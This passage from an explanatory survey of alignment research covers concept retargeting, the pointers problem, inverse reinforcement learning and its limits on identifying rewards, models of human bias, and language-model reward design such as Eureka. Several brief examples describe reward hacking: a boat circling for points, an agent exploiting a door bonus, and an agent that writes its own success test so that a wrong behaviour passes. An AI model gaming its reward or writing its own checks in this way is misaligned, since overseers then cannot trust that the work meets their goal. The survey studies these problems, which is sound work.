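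In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that networks would contain such a search process. He argued that a network might generate ten plans and pick the best, but most of the work would be in generating the ten, and a new target would not change how the network generates them. Another commenter cited the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts all help it win. If someone retargeted it to collect as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

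Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a useful guide wherever the start and exit are. He also pointed out that people can use the same abilities to find housing for 13 guests at two days' notice or to ship books abroad by Christmas. Shah accepted that a network could work this way but still expected real systems to be more specialised. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) avoids the dispute by proposing to extract only the network's world model and write a new search process that uses it.

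Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described a similar intervention in his *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). It applies to systems that plan with a world model and have a learned value function, which makes some thoughts attractive and others unattractive. In Byrnes's simple picture, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. Developers would find the activity pattern that represents "human flourishing", then set its value very high and the value of everything else to zero. The system should then favour plans that involve human flourishing.

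One way to find the pattern is to show the system videos and record what is active when someone says the words "human flourishing". But the recorded pattern might stand for a person saying those words rather than for the concept. A commenter argued that an agent can only care about what it can represent, so if it thinks the moon is a paper circle on the ceiling, it will protect the paper. Byrnes agreed that developers could choose the wrong concept, and added that even the right one could become unclear as circumstances changed. For instance, he thought the system might stop people from enhancing themselves, because enhanced people would match its idea of humans less well.

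*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* suggests using Byrnes's method with instruction-following as the target. Byrnes had given a reason to doubt a closely related target, an AI's concept of itself as helpful. Developers can find the concept of flourishing by showing the system other people, but to find the AI's concept of itself as helpful, they would have to identify when it is being sincerely helpful, which is difficult because pretended helpfulness can look the same.

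Byrnes returned to the plan in August 2025 in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Limiting later changes to a system's desires can help stop it from exploiting faults in its reward. But the result then depends more on the order in which the system learned things, and the system has to work out for itself how old concepts apply to new situations. He offered no solution, and he explores a different approach in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

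In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) still intended to find a target among an AI's concepts and retarget the AI's search toward it, but the tools for this do not exist. *The Story So Far* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how early success in mapping the concepts of very small networks was followed by confusion by 2024 and 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his research team adopted more practical aims. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten people work full-time on the theory behind retargeting.

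### The pointers problem

Better tools would not settle what it means for a machine's concept to match a person's, a question Wentworth raised in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, and a machine with a different model may have nothing that corresponds to them.

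Wentworth's clearest example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. A machine that uses the person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts, so the person's goal has no meaning in it.

Ordinary requests can have a milder form of the problem. Maria may think of "the old bridge files" as one set of documents, but her agent's model contains drafts, email attachments and backup copies, so several collections could fit her words.

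The problem also affects designs that ask people to judge possible futures, as Hibbard's does. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of different worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide in an obscure country might not appear in the pictures, so the person would not mark that world down. If they marked down worlds where mass graves appeared in the news, the AI might learn that they prefer genocides to stay hidden. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve this, because they cannot foresee all the consequences. They may also lack the concepts they need, as a premodern thinker would if asked about genetic engineering.

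Wentworth thinks some concepts are easier to match. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and an alien could notice that studying one tree reveals something about others. But *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a network's versions of the concepts people care about could be very fuzzy.

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates Wentworth's problem from several related ones that readers had confused with it. In the discussion that followed, someone suggested that the right translation between models depends on the person's preferences. For example, a person who cared about ghosts and then stopped believing in them might drop the concern, or might start looking after graves instead. A general rule for matching concepts could not determine which.

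Wentworth and David Lorell have since worked on a mathematical account of when latent variables stay the same across different models of the world. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) says this work still has too few concrete, precisely worked examples, and that the links between the mathematics and the examples are too loose.

### How much each design has to infer

Dewey, Hibbard and Kosoy aim for a full utility function. It would settle every trade-off, including how much clutter Maria would accept to keep one useful record, but an error in it could affect everything the agent did. Wentworth and Byrnes need only a concept, which is less to find. But the concept may not settle the trade-offs, so the network's own reasoning would have to determine what counts as flourishing in cases nobody had considered.

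An agent built on Scientist AI could start with even less, just the meaning of one request and the safety rules that apply to it. If it misread Maria's message, the damage might be limited to one set of files, and she could correct the mistake in her next message. But the agent would depend on its safety rules for anything important that she forgot to mention.

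## Inferring goals from behaviour, and what behaviour cannot settle

All of these designs need a way to infer what people want from what they do. The standard methods come from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

### From choices to a goal posterior

The earliest IRL algorithms assumed that the person behaves optimally. Even under that assumption, many reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by seeking a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as clearly as possible from worse alternatives.

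Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the ambiguity and put probabilities on it. Their human model is the noisy-choice model, in which people usually take the better action but sometimes slip:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot divides each result by the sum over all available actions to get probabilities. β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks what is best for them. They choose at random when β is zero and almost always choose the best action when it is very high. The value of an action includes everything it leads to, so walking to the kitchen can have a high value even if the walk gives no pleasure.

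Suppose an office offers tea and coffee. Tea is worth 1 to a tea-lover and 0 to a coffee-lover, and the values for coffee are reversed. If β is 1, a tea-lover picks tea with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 percent, and a coffee-lover picks it 27 percent of the time. A robot that starts out considering a person equally likely to be either raises its probability that the person is a tea-lover to 73 percent after one choice of tea, 88 percent after two and 95 percent after three. If the fourth choice is coffee, the probability returns to 88 percent.

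The 95 percent depends on β as much as on the three cups. If the person grabs a drink without much thought and β is 0.2, three cups of tea justify only 65 percent confidence. If β is 3, a single cup justifies 95 percent. We also can't separate β from the strength of the preference using the choices alone, because only their product enters the formula, so a careful chooser who slightly prefers tea can make the same choices as a careless one who strongly prefers it.

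Ramachandran and Amir's model also assumes that the person is not experimenting and does not change their policy. A new employee who tries each drink once would break both assumptions.

The prior can include knowledge about the kind of task. For a task with a destination, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that gives most situations low reward and a few high reward. For an adventure game, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. They tested the method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated agent that behaved well but not perfectly. It recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. They also proved that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm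 is equivalent to keeping only the most probable reward function under a particular prior.

Many later methods have gone back to a single answer, because computing a full posterior takes a lot of computation in large problems. The largest published application, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. It improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers know their roads and mostly want to arrive, so it is reasonable to assume they choose well. But an agent that is supposed to act on its uncertainty about the goal needs the posterior, which these methods don't compute.

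### A written reward as evidence

People can also reveal what they want by writing a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about the intended one. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on maps with dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function gives lava no meaningful value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

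Inverse reward design applies the noisy-choice model to Alice's choice of reward function:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × value, under the intended reward, of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

Alice is likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she likes on her own maps. Those maps contain no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava heavily, one that ignores it and one that favours it would all have produced the same behaviour there. Her choice therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava's reward as it was before. In the experiments, the robot planned for the worst of the reward functions it still considered plausible, so it went around the lava.

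The same reasoning applies when two measures match in training but differ in new conditions. In one version of the experiment, two sensors gave the same readings for the terrain on the training maps but different readings for lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. The written reward happened to use one sensor, but a reward using the other would have fitted Alice's maps equally well. The robot went to a target that both sensors registered as the target. In CoastRunners, the two measures would be points and winning.

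Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps by measuring how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw measurements per square, and the simulated designer had built nothing to detect lava. The robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal one in both cases. Its advantage was least reliable when the written reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

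The experiment involved no human designers, so it could not test whether real engineers make the assumed kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the intended reward, or something close to it, must be among those the robot considers. If the robot describes terrain only by its colour values and considers only weighted sums of them, probably none of its candidate rewards will be right. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

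A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), describes a system that asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions whose answers would be most informative. This did substantially better in test environments than the original method. Some of the information came from comparisons between two kinds of flawed behaviour, which a designer cannot provide by demonstrating only the best behaviour.

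Inverse reward design resembles the way people interpret ordinary speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Alice's silence about lava would be informative in the same way if she had seen lava and chosen not to mention it. To interpret her silence, the robot therefore has to know what she had seen when she wrote the reward function.

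### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with more observations of the same kind, the robot might not be able to work out which reward function is right. Suppose the tea-lover works at a desk, goes through a door into the kitchen for each drink and then comes back. One reward function gives 1 point for every cup of tea. Another does the same but also adds 5 points for entering the kitchen and subtracts 5 for leaving. The tea-lover always comes out again, so the extra points cancel and both reward functions predict the same behaviour.

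Suppose builders replace the door with a faulty revolving one that always returns people to the corridor. An agent with the first reward function would look for tea elsewhere, while an agent with the second would keep going through the door, gaining 5 points each time, like the boat in the lagoon.

The general form of this ambiguity is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here r is the true reward for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. The function h can assign any number to each situation, E is an average over what may happen next, and γ discounts later rewards. In the office, h is 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. Every choice of h gives a reward function that fits the behaviour as well as the true one, as long as actions keep the same consequences. Rawat and Rust explain that these reward functions can lead to different behaviour when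 the consequences change.

This matters because the main reason to infer a reward is to help a robot cope with new conditions. If it only had to repeat what people do in familiar conditions, it could copy them.

Recent theoretical work describes this limit more precisely but does not remove it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy under the noisy-choice model. For any assignment of long-term values to situations, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. The behaviour does not determine the values, so narrowing the set of reward functions requires extra assumptions, such as that only a few situations carry any reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a better algorithm cannot help, because two reward functions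 that generate the same data with the same probabilities cannot be distinguished using that data alone.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with very general sets of situations and actions, including continuous ones. It adds a second source of ambiguity, because the reward can take any value in situations that the person's behaviour never leads to. For example, a record of the tea-lover's behaviour at the office doesn't settle what they would want in a fire.

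The problem remains when several parties respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward that leads to nearly the same responses, rather than the exact reward. Even this weaker goal can be impossible to achieve when the data come from a single fixed pair of policies.

Watching people in different conditions helps. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. In the office, the revolving door would be the second environment. If the tea-lover tried the door once and then walked to a café, the robot could rule out the reward for going through it. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that does a series of tasks for someone and receives a demonstration whenever it surprises them. The aim is to keep the number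 of surprises low.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices. They often fix the reward of one action in every situation, for example by assuming that having no drink is always worth zero. This leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as the behaviour can determine. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions about new conditions. They add that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour, so an agent may be useful without settling every ambiguity.

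### The coffee-lover who chooses badly

All of these results assume that the person chooses fairly well. Suppose β is minus 1, so that the person systematically favours what they like less. Such a coffee-lover picks tea with probability 1/(1 + 1/e), or 73 percent, the same as an ordinary tea-lover, so the robot cannot tell the two apart by their choices, however long it watches.

What the robot can learn from the same evidence about tea depends on its assumption about β. If it considers both values of β equally likely, its posterior probability that the person wants tea stays at 50 percent after three cups or three thousand. If it gives minus 1 a prior probability of only 10 percent, the posterior reaches 86 percent after three cups but can never exceed 90 percent.

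Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a general preference for simple explanations does not rule out the systematically bad chooser, even though such a chooser seems absurd. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy.

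Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with any policy. If a person always takes tea, one can choose any reward function and still explain the behaviour by pairing it with a planner that takes tea regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever an agent does, some reward function it has not excluded would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

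Their argument about simplicity measures an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the policy also contains the information needed to produce it, because a short piece of code can apply the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann then describe three explanations that add almost nothing to that length:

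- The person wants nothing and simply follows the policy.
- The person wants to perform each action that the policy contains, for its own sake, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid each of those actions and always fails.

All three are therefore among the simplest explanations, but they would be poor guides for an assistant. If it believed the first, it would have nothing to do for the person. If it believed the second, it would never recognise the person's mistakes. If it believed the third, it would try to prevent everything the person did.

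A similar argument applies to the explanation that people would accept, which pairs the right reward with the right planner. If we put a minus sign in front of the reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the two changes cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. Both changes take very little code, so we can barely use simplicity to tell a person's real goals from their exact opposite.

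These results depend on the programming language used to measure length, since someone could design a language in which the right answer has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which steps such as adding a minus sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the acceptable explanation is much longer than the three above. Their main reason is that human error is so detailed. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect and specify which effects are mistakes, which people disagree about across cultures and even with themselves. This argument is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend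 on it, because the reversed goal already shows that simplicity alone isn't enough to identify the right goal.

Unlike the kitchen-door problem, this one does not go away when the robot sees more environments, because a person who pursues the opposite of what they want can do so everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Kosoy's formula for PreDCA includes one by crediting people with goals that they achieve better than chance, which rules out the possibility that someone loves coffee but keeps ending up with tea.

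The argument also applies to Scientist AI, whose prior gives more probability to shorter descriptions of the world. If two accounts of what Maria wants predict the same records, the data cannot show which is right. The prior will then favour the shorter one, which may not be the one Maria would recognise.

### Small errors in the human model

A model of human behaviour that is roughly right but leaves something out is a more realistic worry than one in which people always pursue the opposite of what they want. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

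In the worst case, a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this in their first theorem, which covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed human model, they can construct a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest error possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. For example, a driver might be likely to steer at 10 degrees but very unlikely to steer at 10.1. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this.

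Their second theorem gives a guarantee if the probabilities change smoothly enough with the reward:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the divergence between the choices the person actually makes and those the model would predict given the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens away from the best-fitting reward. Roughly, the condition requires that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it does not become attractive again as the reward rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, but many ordinary biases satisfy it.

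They tested this on small grid maps where the demonstrator could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth an unknown amount more. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated that chance, which made them too eager to try for the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In each case, a small error in the model of the demonstrator led to a small error in the estimate of the goal's worth.

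They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from their play. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed skilled play put the pad in the wrong place. Hong and colleagues improved the model in stages by mixing in more of a policy that imitated the 10 players, and the error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved.

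This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. Only one number was unknown, and each new model was a step towards an answer the researchers already had. They also assumed that the data determine the reward uniquely, which sets aside the ambiguities described above.

The guarantee is also hard to use in practice because the error in the human model depends on the true reward. In the earlier example, a robot that assumes a β of 1 watches a coffee-lover whose β is minus 1. Given the true reward, the robot's model would predict tea 27 percent of the time, but the person picks it 73 percent of the time, so the model is badly wrong. But the robot doesn't know the true reward, so it infers that the person prefers tea, and its predictions are then perfect. A human model can therefore predict behaviour perfectly without being close to the truth in the sense that the theorem requires.

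A person's bias can even help a robot infer what they want, if the robot knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person keeps away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour does not show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a robot that knew about the optimism could infer the person's preference from the direction they took.

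### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries to learn human biases with a neural network, since nobody can list them all. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A robot that attributed this to short-sightedness instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could do it again.

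The researchers used simulated demonstrators, so they knew the true rewards. One demonstrator planned optimally, and the others had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence about risky moves or a weakness for nearby temptations. Each also had a noisy version. The demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. A neural network learned how they planned, and the researchers then worked backwards through it to find the rewards that best explained the behaviour. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

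Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that this cannot work without some assumption, so Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, so that it could learn the biases, and then had it infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. In the other, they gave it no known rewards but started it as a model of an optimal planner, which training then adjusted.

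| What the method assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Always plans optimally | 67.0% |
| Chooses noisily, with no other bias | 79.7% |
| Has unknown biases, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Has unknown biases, but is close to optimal | 85.0% or 86.4%, depending on the training method |
| Has unknown biases, with no other assumption | −3.9% or 2.6%, depending on the training method |

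Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones. When the researchers removed the optimal starting point (last row), the network still predicted the demonstrator's actions at least as well, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. With the optimal demonstrator, for example, one version without the starting point predicted 72 percent of actions on new maps, compared with 64 percent for the same method with it, but earned less than 3 percent of the available reward.

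Learning also introduced error, because the network only approximated a planner. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98 percent of the maximum, compared with about 87 percent for the network. The exact planner also scored at least 96 percent with most of the biased demonstrators when they had no noise, although it had no information about their biases. If someone eventually reaches the best square, a robot can work out which one it is without understanding the detour. But with the demonstrator whose only flaw was noise, the exact planner's score fell to 9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that agents will need a mixture of learning and built-in knowledge about human biases, at least until better learned planners exist. They did not test any of this on real people.

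### Rationality, speech and beliefs

The obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to assume that people are roughly rational. Shah and colleagues' results support this, since even a loose version of the assumption raised the score from about zero to about 85 percent. The assumption rules out reversed goals, but it does not settle how irrational a person is in a particular case. If someone who says they are cutting down on caffeine takes a third coffee, an observer who assumes they are roughly rational could conclude either that they want the coffee or that they gave in to temptation.

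Another reply is to use speech as well as behaviour. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes work that treats orders, physical corrections and written rewards as further evidence of what a person wants. Asking the graduate student would reveal that they had hoped to finish early. Speech can also help with the tea problem. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to a β of 1 and a β of minus 1, and the person says they prefer tea. If people tell the truth about their drinks 90 percent of the time, whether or not they choose well, the robot's probability that this person wants tea rises from 50 to 90 percent. After three cups of tea, the robot also becomes 86 percent confident that the person chooses well, which will help it interpret their other choices.

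But the 90 percent figure is another assumption. Speech is also behaviour, and a person who acts against their own preferences might describe them wrongly too. If the coffee-lover's bad judgement extends to what they say, the robot is back at 50 percent. Speech helps because we can reasonably assume that people make different mistakes when they talk than when they act, but their words alone can't establish this.

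A third reply is to infer beliefs and goals together. A coffee-lover may take tea because there is an out-of-order sign on the coffee machine. A robot that ignores beliefs will treat this choice as evidence that the person prefers tea, and if the sign stays up for ten days, the robot will become more than 99.99 percent confident of that preference. But if the robot observes only the choices, adding beliefs makes the problem harder. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, a complete record of someone's behaviour determines 20 independent probabilities. From these, the robot would have to infer 30 numbers for the rewards and nearly 300 more for beliefs about what each action leads to.

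Economists often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, which would be wrong for a coffee-lover who trusted an outdated sign. Sometimes researchers can instead start from a known goal and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers took it as known that professional tennis players want to win, and could then infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances.

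A richer world model would help most with inferring the person's beliefs. It could use evidence beyond their choices, such as whether they walked past the sign and whether anyone told them about the repair. It could also use what psychologists have learned about common mistakes to recognise the student's optimism about deadlines. Whenever its records covered people in changed conditions, it would provide a second environment. All of this evidence would justify a narrower posterior.

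More accurate predictions, however, do not supply the assumption about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A model trained on human writing could learn what those shared judgements are. If someone asked it in English whether a colleague wants tea, "wants" would have its ordinary sense, which excludes a person who always pursues the opposite of what they want. A system like Scientist AI, which answers questions in ordinary language, might therefore avoid inferring reversed goals.

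Scientist AI would have more trouble where people's judgements differ. One person may think a colleague works late out of ambition, while another thinks the colleague has misjudged their workload. Both opinions would be communication acts in Scientist AI's training data, and the colleague's behaviour might fit both equally well. The predictor could learn who tends to hold which opinion, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a mistake.

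## How language models turn instructions into rewards

People often say what they want, and language models have made it much easier to use these instructions. Researchers have tried four ways to turn an instruction into a goal. A language model can judge whether an agent's behaviour fits the instruction, write a reward function as code, score results against written criteria, or estimate how likely someone with a particular goal would be to use those words. The last method keeps track of several possible goals, while the others usually produce a single reward.

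Suppose Omar asks a household robot to "clear the table," which has dirty plates and a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on it. He may want only the plates gone, or he may need the whole surface.

### Using a verdict as the reward

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in place of a reward function. Before training, the user describes the behaviour they want or gives a few examples of it. After each attempt, a program sends GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's description or examples, an account of what the agent did, and a question about whether this was what the user wanted. Another program turns the answer into a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on these rewards.

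A simulated version of Omar's robot might take the plates to the sink and leave the puzzle. If GPT-3 classified the table as not clear, the robot would receive a reward of 0, and over many attempts it would learn to put the puzzle away too.

Kwon and colleagues chose tasks with goals that are hard to express as a formula. In one, two agents bargain over books, hats and balls, and the user wants their agent to have a particular style, such as stubborn or versatile. GPT-3 judged whether the agent showed that style, using a prompt that contained three example negotiations, each with a short explanation. During training, 90 percent of its judgments agreed with the researchers' own definitions of the styles, compared with 50 percent for a conventional classifier trained on the same three negotiations. Agents trained on GPT-3's judgments showed the right style 80 percent of the time, and those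 trained on the researchers' definitions did so 84 percent of the time.

In a simpler game about accepting or rejecting offers of money, GPT-3 stayed accurate with only one example and its explanation, but removing the explanation lowered its accuracy by an average of 32 percent.

GPT-3 needed no examples for well-known concepts. The researchers showed it two-player games with four possible outcomes and asked which outcomes met a standard such as equality. Only 61 percent of its answers contained no wrong outcomes, but the agents trained on its answers chose a correct outcome 88 percent of the time, because an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome.

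An accurate classifier can still provide a poor reward signal. The conventional classifier was about as accurate as GPT-3 at recognising versatile negotiation, but only because it output "no" 96 percent of the time and most of the negotiations were not versatile. An agent trained on those outputs was rarely rewarded for versatility, so it did not learn to negotiate that way.

In a pilot study, 10 people picked a style, or made up their own, and labelled three examples. They rated the resulting agent 3.7 out of 5 on average for matching their style, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained with the labels reversed. The study is small, but it is the part of the work closest to Omar's situation, because nobody had a formula for what these people meant.

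The reward contains almost no information about uncertainty. A "no" gives the robot 0 whether GPT-3 was nearly certain or almost undecided. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest basing the reward on the probabilities the model assigns to its words. That would help the agent learn but would not make it cautious. If an empty table earned 0.7 and a table with only the puzzle on it earned 0.4, the trained robot would dismantle the puzzle every time.

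### Writing the reward as code

Asking a language model about every attempt takes a large number of queries. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, instead used GPT-4 to set up a reward function that a separate planner could then maximise. GPT-4 first expands the user's instruction into a description of the motion, following a template. In a second step it turns the description into settings for a reward made of ready-made terms:

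reward = −Σ weight × distance from target

One term might compare the height of the robot's body with a target height. GPT-4 chooses the weights and targets, and the planner continually works out the movements that bring the robot closest to the targets. The user can watch the result at once and ask for changes.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a hand, including walking on two legs and opening a tap. The system reliably completed 90 percent of them, compared with 50 percent for an alternative in which the language model combined ready-made skills.

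In Omar's case, GPT-4 might set a target of zero objects on the table, or it might set a target position for each plate and leave the puzzle out of the reward. Either choice would commit the robot to one interpretation of his instruction before it moved.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed the ready-made terms and had GPT-4 write the reward as a free-form program. They gave GPT-4 a compact description of the objects in the simulator and the functions it could call. Running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 reduced the share of faulty programs from 10 percent to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, training with the generated rewards worked about as well as with expert-written ones, or better.

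In another of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to lie down, but the instruction was ambiguous because it didn't specify which way up. GPT-4 wrote a reward and the robot learned to lie down. A person then watched the video and said which way up its body should be, so GPT-4 rewrote the reward and training started again. The correction worked, but it came only after a full training run and depended on somebody noticing the problem. Similarly, Omar would find out how GPT-4 had interpreted "clear the table" by watching a video of the robot breaking up a simulated puzzle.

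### Eureka's search for better rewards

Experts also revise their rewards by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89 percent said that the rewards they ended up with were not the best possible. Eureka automates the process:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
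2. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy with each reward function that runs.
3. A fitness function, which people have supplied, scores the trained policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a summary of how each of its parts changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka runs five separate searches per task, each lasting five rounds, so it can try up to 400 reward functions. It keeps the one with the highest fitness.

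The summary in the last step helps GPT-4 decide what to change. For example, if a bonus stays at zero throughout training, the policy has never earned it and so cannot have learned from it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, average performance on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

Eureka's rewards were compared with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, across 29 simulated tasks and 10 types of robot. Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on 24 tasks, or 83 percent, with an average improvement of 52 percent on a normalised scale. The result is more impressive because the training settings had been chosen to suit the human-written rewards. Eureka's rewards tended to differ from the human ones. In a few cases the two were negatively correlated, so behaviour that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other, yet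 Eureka's version trained a much better policy.

However, "better" here means a higher score on the fitness function, which somebody wrote by hand to state the goal. For many of the tasks, this function only checks for success, such as whether a pair of robot hands has turned a cup by 180 degrees. Eureka's rewards guide a learner towards a goal that people have already specified. If the fitness function for CoastRunners had been the game's points, Eureka would have looked for a reward that made the boat even better at circling the lagoon.

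Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function may not match what people want. In one experiment they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid was running. The final policy ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the one from the original search.

Eureka also discards uncertainty about what the user wants. Its 16 candidate rewards are different ways of training a policy to do well on the same test, not different hypotheses about the user's goal. Inverse reward design, by contrast, kept every reward that could explain the designer's choice and planned for the worst of them.

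Work in 2026 has mostly improved the search for reward functions. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree and selects which branches to develop, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier reward functions. *RDA* (2026) uses a model to diagnose what went wrong from images of the robot's behaviour, whereas Eureka's summary contains only numbers. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids repeated training by revising the robot's behaviour after each trial, but it performs somewhat worse on tasks that benefit from long training.

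*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) changes Eureka more significantly, rebuilding it with GPT-6 Astra for comparison with its own method. In this version, the agent writes the reward, the simulated task and the program that evaluates success. This removes the need for people to write a fitness function, but it also removes an independent check. If the agent took "clear the table" to mean an empty surface, it could write both the reward and the test to match that reading, and a robot that dismantled the puzzle would pass.

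### Written principles and rubrics

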